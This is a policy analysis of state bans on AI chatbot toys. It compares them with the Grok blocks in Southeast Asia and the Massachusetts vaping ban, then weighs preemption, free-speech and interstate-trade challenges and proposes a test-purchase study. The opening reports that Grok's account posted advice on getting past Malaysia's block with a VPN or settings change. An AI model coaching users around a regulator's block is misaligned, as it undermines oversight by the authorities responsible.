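In January 2026 Indonesia and then Malaysia blocked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, after users had used it to make sexual images of real women and children. These blocks were easier to get around than Italy's because the governments had to act against the company's wishes. Grok's account on X posted that a VPN or a change of settings would get users past the Malaysian block.

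Malaysia restored access to Grok on 23 January, after about 12 days, once X had confirmed that it had added safeguards. The regulator said it would keep monitoring the service. Indonesia followed on 1 February, after X sent a letter describing its steps against misuse. Indonesia called the return conditional and said it could block Grok again if it found more violations.

These terms were vaguer than Italy's. Neither government announced a failure rate or a test that outsiders could repeat, so it is hard to know whether the safeguards were good enough or the governments were satisfied with the companies' promises. The threat of a second block was probably more useful than the letter, because it gave the company a reason to keep its promises.

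### Massachusetts and vaping

A ban on physical goods is a closer comparison for toys. On 24 September 2019 Governor Charlie Baker of Massachusetts banned the sale of all vaping products for four months, because people across the United States were falling ill with a serious lung injury and nobody knew why.

Vaping companies sued immediately. A federal judge refused to suspend the ban, but in October a state judge ruled that officials had probably acted unlawfully by skipping the procedure for emergency regulations. The judge gave them a week to correct this for nicotine products, and they kept the ban in place by issuing a proper regulation. In November the same judge ruled that the health department had no authority over vaping products for medical cannabis patients, and the state's cannabis regulator imposed its own restriction.

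These rulings concerned procedure and authority. They threaten the toy bans less because legislatures passed those bans. The Massachusetts ban ended on 11 December, six weeks early, after the state adopted a permanent law against flavoured tobacco and vaping products. By then, investigators had linked most of the injuries to an additive in illicit cannabis vapes.

Shops mostly obeyed Massachusetts' ban on e-cigarette sales. Using shop till records, Fatma Romeh Ali and colleagues estimated in 2022 that the ban cut sales by about 94% compared with states that had no such restriction. But till records of this kind leave out online sales and most specialist vape shops, and they don't show what Massachusetts residents bought elsewhere. Vape shops in southern New Hampshire reported a rush of customers from Massachusetts.

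Massachusetts's permanent law gives a better idea of how much buying can move to neighbouring states. In the year after the state banned menthol cigarettes in June 2020, its cigarette sales fell by about a quarter, while sales in New Hampshire and Rhode Island rose by around a fifth, according to the Tax Foundation, a think tank that criticised the law. The pandemic may have caused some of that shift by changing where people travelled and shopped.

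People also switched products. Researchers at Juul, an e-cigarette company, estimated that stores in Massachusetts sold more cigarettes during the vaping ban than they would have without it. Juul had an interest in that result, but independent studies of other e-cigarette restrictions have also found that some people go back to smoking.

A toy ban has one advantage over a vaping ban, because young children aren't addicted to chatbot toys and can't drive to New Hampshire to buy them. But it would be harder to enforce in shops, because toy sellers don't need licences. Tobacco shops do, so inspectors in Massachusetts had a list of places to visit and could threaten to take a licence away.

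### Which products are easiest to police

| Product | Who can cut off the supply | Main way round a ban |
|---|---|---|
| AI toy from a known brand | The maker and a few large retailers | Buying it in another state |
| AI toy from an unknown foreign seller | Online marketplaces | A new seller name, or a parcel from abroad |
| Chatbot that one company runs | That company | A VPN |
| Open-weight model | Nobody, once people have copies | Downloading it |

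The ban is easiest to enforce against the branded toys in the first row. Their makers have reputations and assets, the stock is stored in warehouses, and the toys usually can't talk without the maker's server, so the maker can refuse to activate them in a state with a ban. One maker, Miko, told Giella that it is working to comply with state laws.

A chatbot on a server is easy to switch off if its owner cooperates, as OpenAI did in Italy, but customers need only a few minutes to get round the block or switch to a competitor. The police departments that lost access to Amazon's facial recognition in 2020 could likewise buy from other companies.

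This makes toys a relatively easy test for sales bans on AI. If the bans in California and New York work well, that will be good evidence for banning other physical AI products, much weaker evidence for banning apps, and almost no evidence for banning models that people can copy.

### Could federal law override the bans?

Neither toy law seems to have faced a lawsuit by early December 2026. A company would probably challenge New York's first, because the usual way to challenge a law before it takes effect is to sue the official who enforces it, and California's law names no such official. In 2021 the Supreme Court rejected most early challenges to a Texas abortion law for the same reason. A toymaker could still argue that California's attorney general has power to enforce the ban through the state's unfair competition law.

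Challengers could argue that federal policy overrides the bans. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that his administration considered too burdensome. The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and officials to draft a federal law that would override them.

The order says that the proposed legislation should not override state laws on child safety, but this exception does not cover the task force's lawsuits. The task force could therefore sue over the toy bans, though the administration seems unlikely to go to court to put chatbots back into children's toys.

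A president can't cancel a state law by executive order. Congress can override state laws, but it has not passed a general law overriding state AI rules. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on such rules from a budget bill. There are two federal toy bills. The Duckworth-Murkowski bill would leave the state bans in place, and Representative Moore's would add a national ban.

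Existing product safety law gives companies a slightly better argument. Once a federal safety standard covers a risk of injury, states generally can't set a different standard for the same risk. But the federal Toy Standard doesn't cover what a toy says, and companies would struggle to persuade a judge that the federal government has already dealt with a risk that the CPSC says is outside its powers. If Congress or the agency later adopted rules for what toys say, the companies' argument would become much stronger.

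### Is a talking bear's answer free speech?

The First Amendment is probably the most serious threat to the bans. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors. The Court held that games are protected speech and that the state had to show a direct link between the games and harm to children. California's studies mostly showed correlations, and the Court said that "ambiguous proof will not suffice".

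This is a problem for supporters of the toy bans, who mainly argue that nobody yet knows how much harm the toys do. A legislature can reasonably stop sales while it waits for evidence, but under *Brown* a state needs the evidence before it restricts speech because of its content. The toy laws are also stricter in one respect than the video game law, which let parents buy the games for their children. Because neither toy law contains findings, the states' lawyers would have to assemble the evidence themselves.

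One of the states' two main replies is that a chatbot's answers may not be speech at all, since no person chose the words. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold, at an early stage of the lawsuit over Sewell Setzer's death, that a chatbot's output is protected speech. The case settled before any higher court considered the question. Companies can answer that people choose a chatbot's training, instructions and character, and that users have their own right to hear what it says. A parent might say, for example, that she bought a talking toy bear because she likes its stories.

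The second reply is that the laws restrict a product regardless of its message. A court that agreed would apply an easier test, under which the ban must serve an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. The Supreme Court used that test in January 2025 when it upheld the law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app, relying on the government's concerns about data collection. A state could similarly point to microphones that record three-year-olds. The company would reply that a rule against keeping the recordings would solve that problem while still allowing the toy bear to talk.

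New York's law may be more vulnerable than California's on this point because its definition seems to draw a distinction based on content. Under that definition, a toy bear that talks only about dinosaurs is legal, but one that also asks whether a child is sad may not be. California's definition depends less on what the chatbot talks about, though its exception for video games also refers to particular topics.

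No court has decided whether to treat the toys as ordinary products or like video games. Both bans will almost certainly survive if a court treats the toys as ordinary products, but they are at serious risk of being struck down if it treats them like video games.

### Burdens on trade between states

Companies could also argue that two states are in effect making rules for the whole country. Amazon's removal covered every state, and a small toymaker may not want to design one bear for Texas and another for California.

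The Supreme Court heard a similar complaint in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers lived in very small pens, and almost all the pork sold there came from other states. Farmers said the law would force them to change their barns across the country. The Court upheld the law. The justices agreed that a state law that treats local and outside companies alike isn't invalid merely because it affects business elsewhere.

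The toy bans treat in-state and out-of-state companies alike, and they are easier to obey than California's pork law because a toy company can refuse orders from two states, while a farmer has to raise a pig differently from the start. Most of the Supreme Court justices in the pork case left room to strike down a law whose burden on trade is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits. A toymaker could try that argument, but it would have to show a heavy burden on trade between states, and lost sales in two states are unlikely to be enough.

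New York's ban applies to toys made or sold "in this state", while California's has no such phrase, which could cause a small problem. Courts normally assume that a state's laws apply only within its borders, so they would probably read the missing words into the text.

### Test purchases and a first ruling

A consumer group could cheaply test whether the bans in California and New York work. Starting in March 2027, it could try to buy the same 200 chatbot toys for delivery to each of those states and to a state without a ban. It would record how many arrived and set up each one to see whether the chatbot worked. Two hundred orders per state are enough to distinguish a state where 5% succeed from one where 15% do. If hardly any toys reach New York but many reach California, the attorney general's penalties in New York probably matter. If few reach any of the three states, retailers' own policies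 are the main reason.

Six months later, the group should retest the toys it already has to find any that gained a chatbot through an update. It should also ask a few hundred parents in each state whether their child has a chatbot toy and where it came from, because test orders would miss toys that families bring home from Nevada or New Jersey.

A court will have to decide the free speech question. An early ruling would be useful even if the state lost, as long as the judge explained what evidence would have been enough. If the state would have needed proof that the toys harm children, legislators can't use a sales ban to keep the toys off the market while researchers study whether they do. They would have to pay for the research while the toys are still on sale, or write narrower rules about recordings, age labels and dangerous answers.
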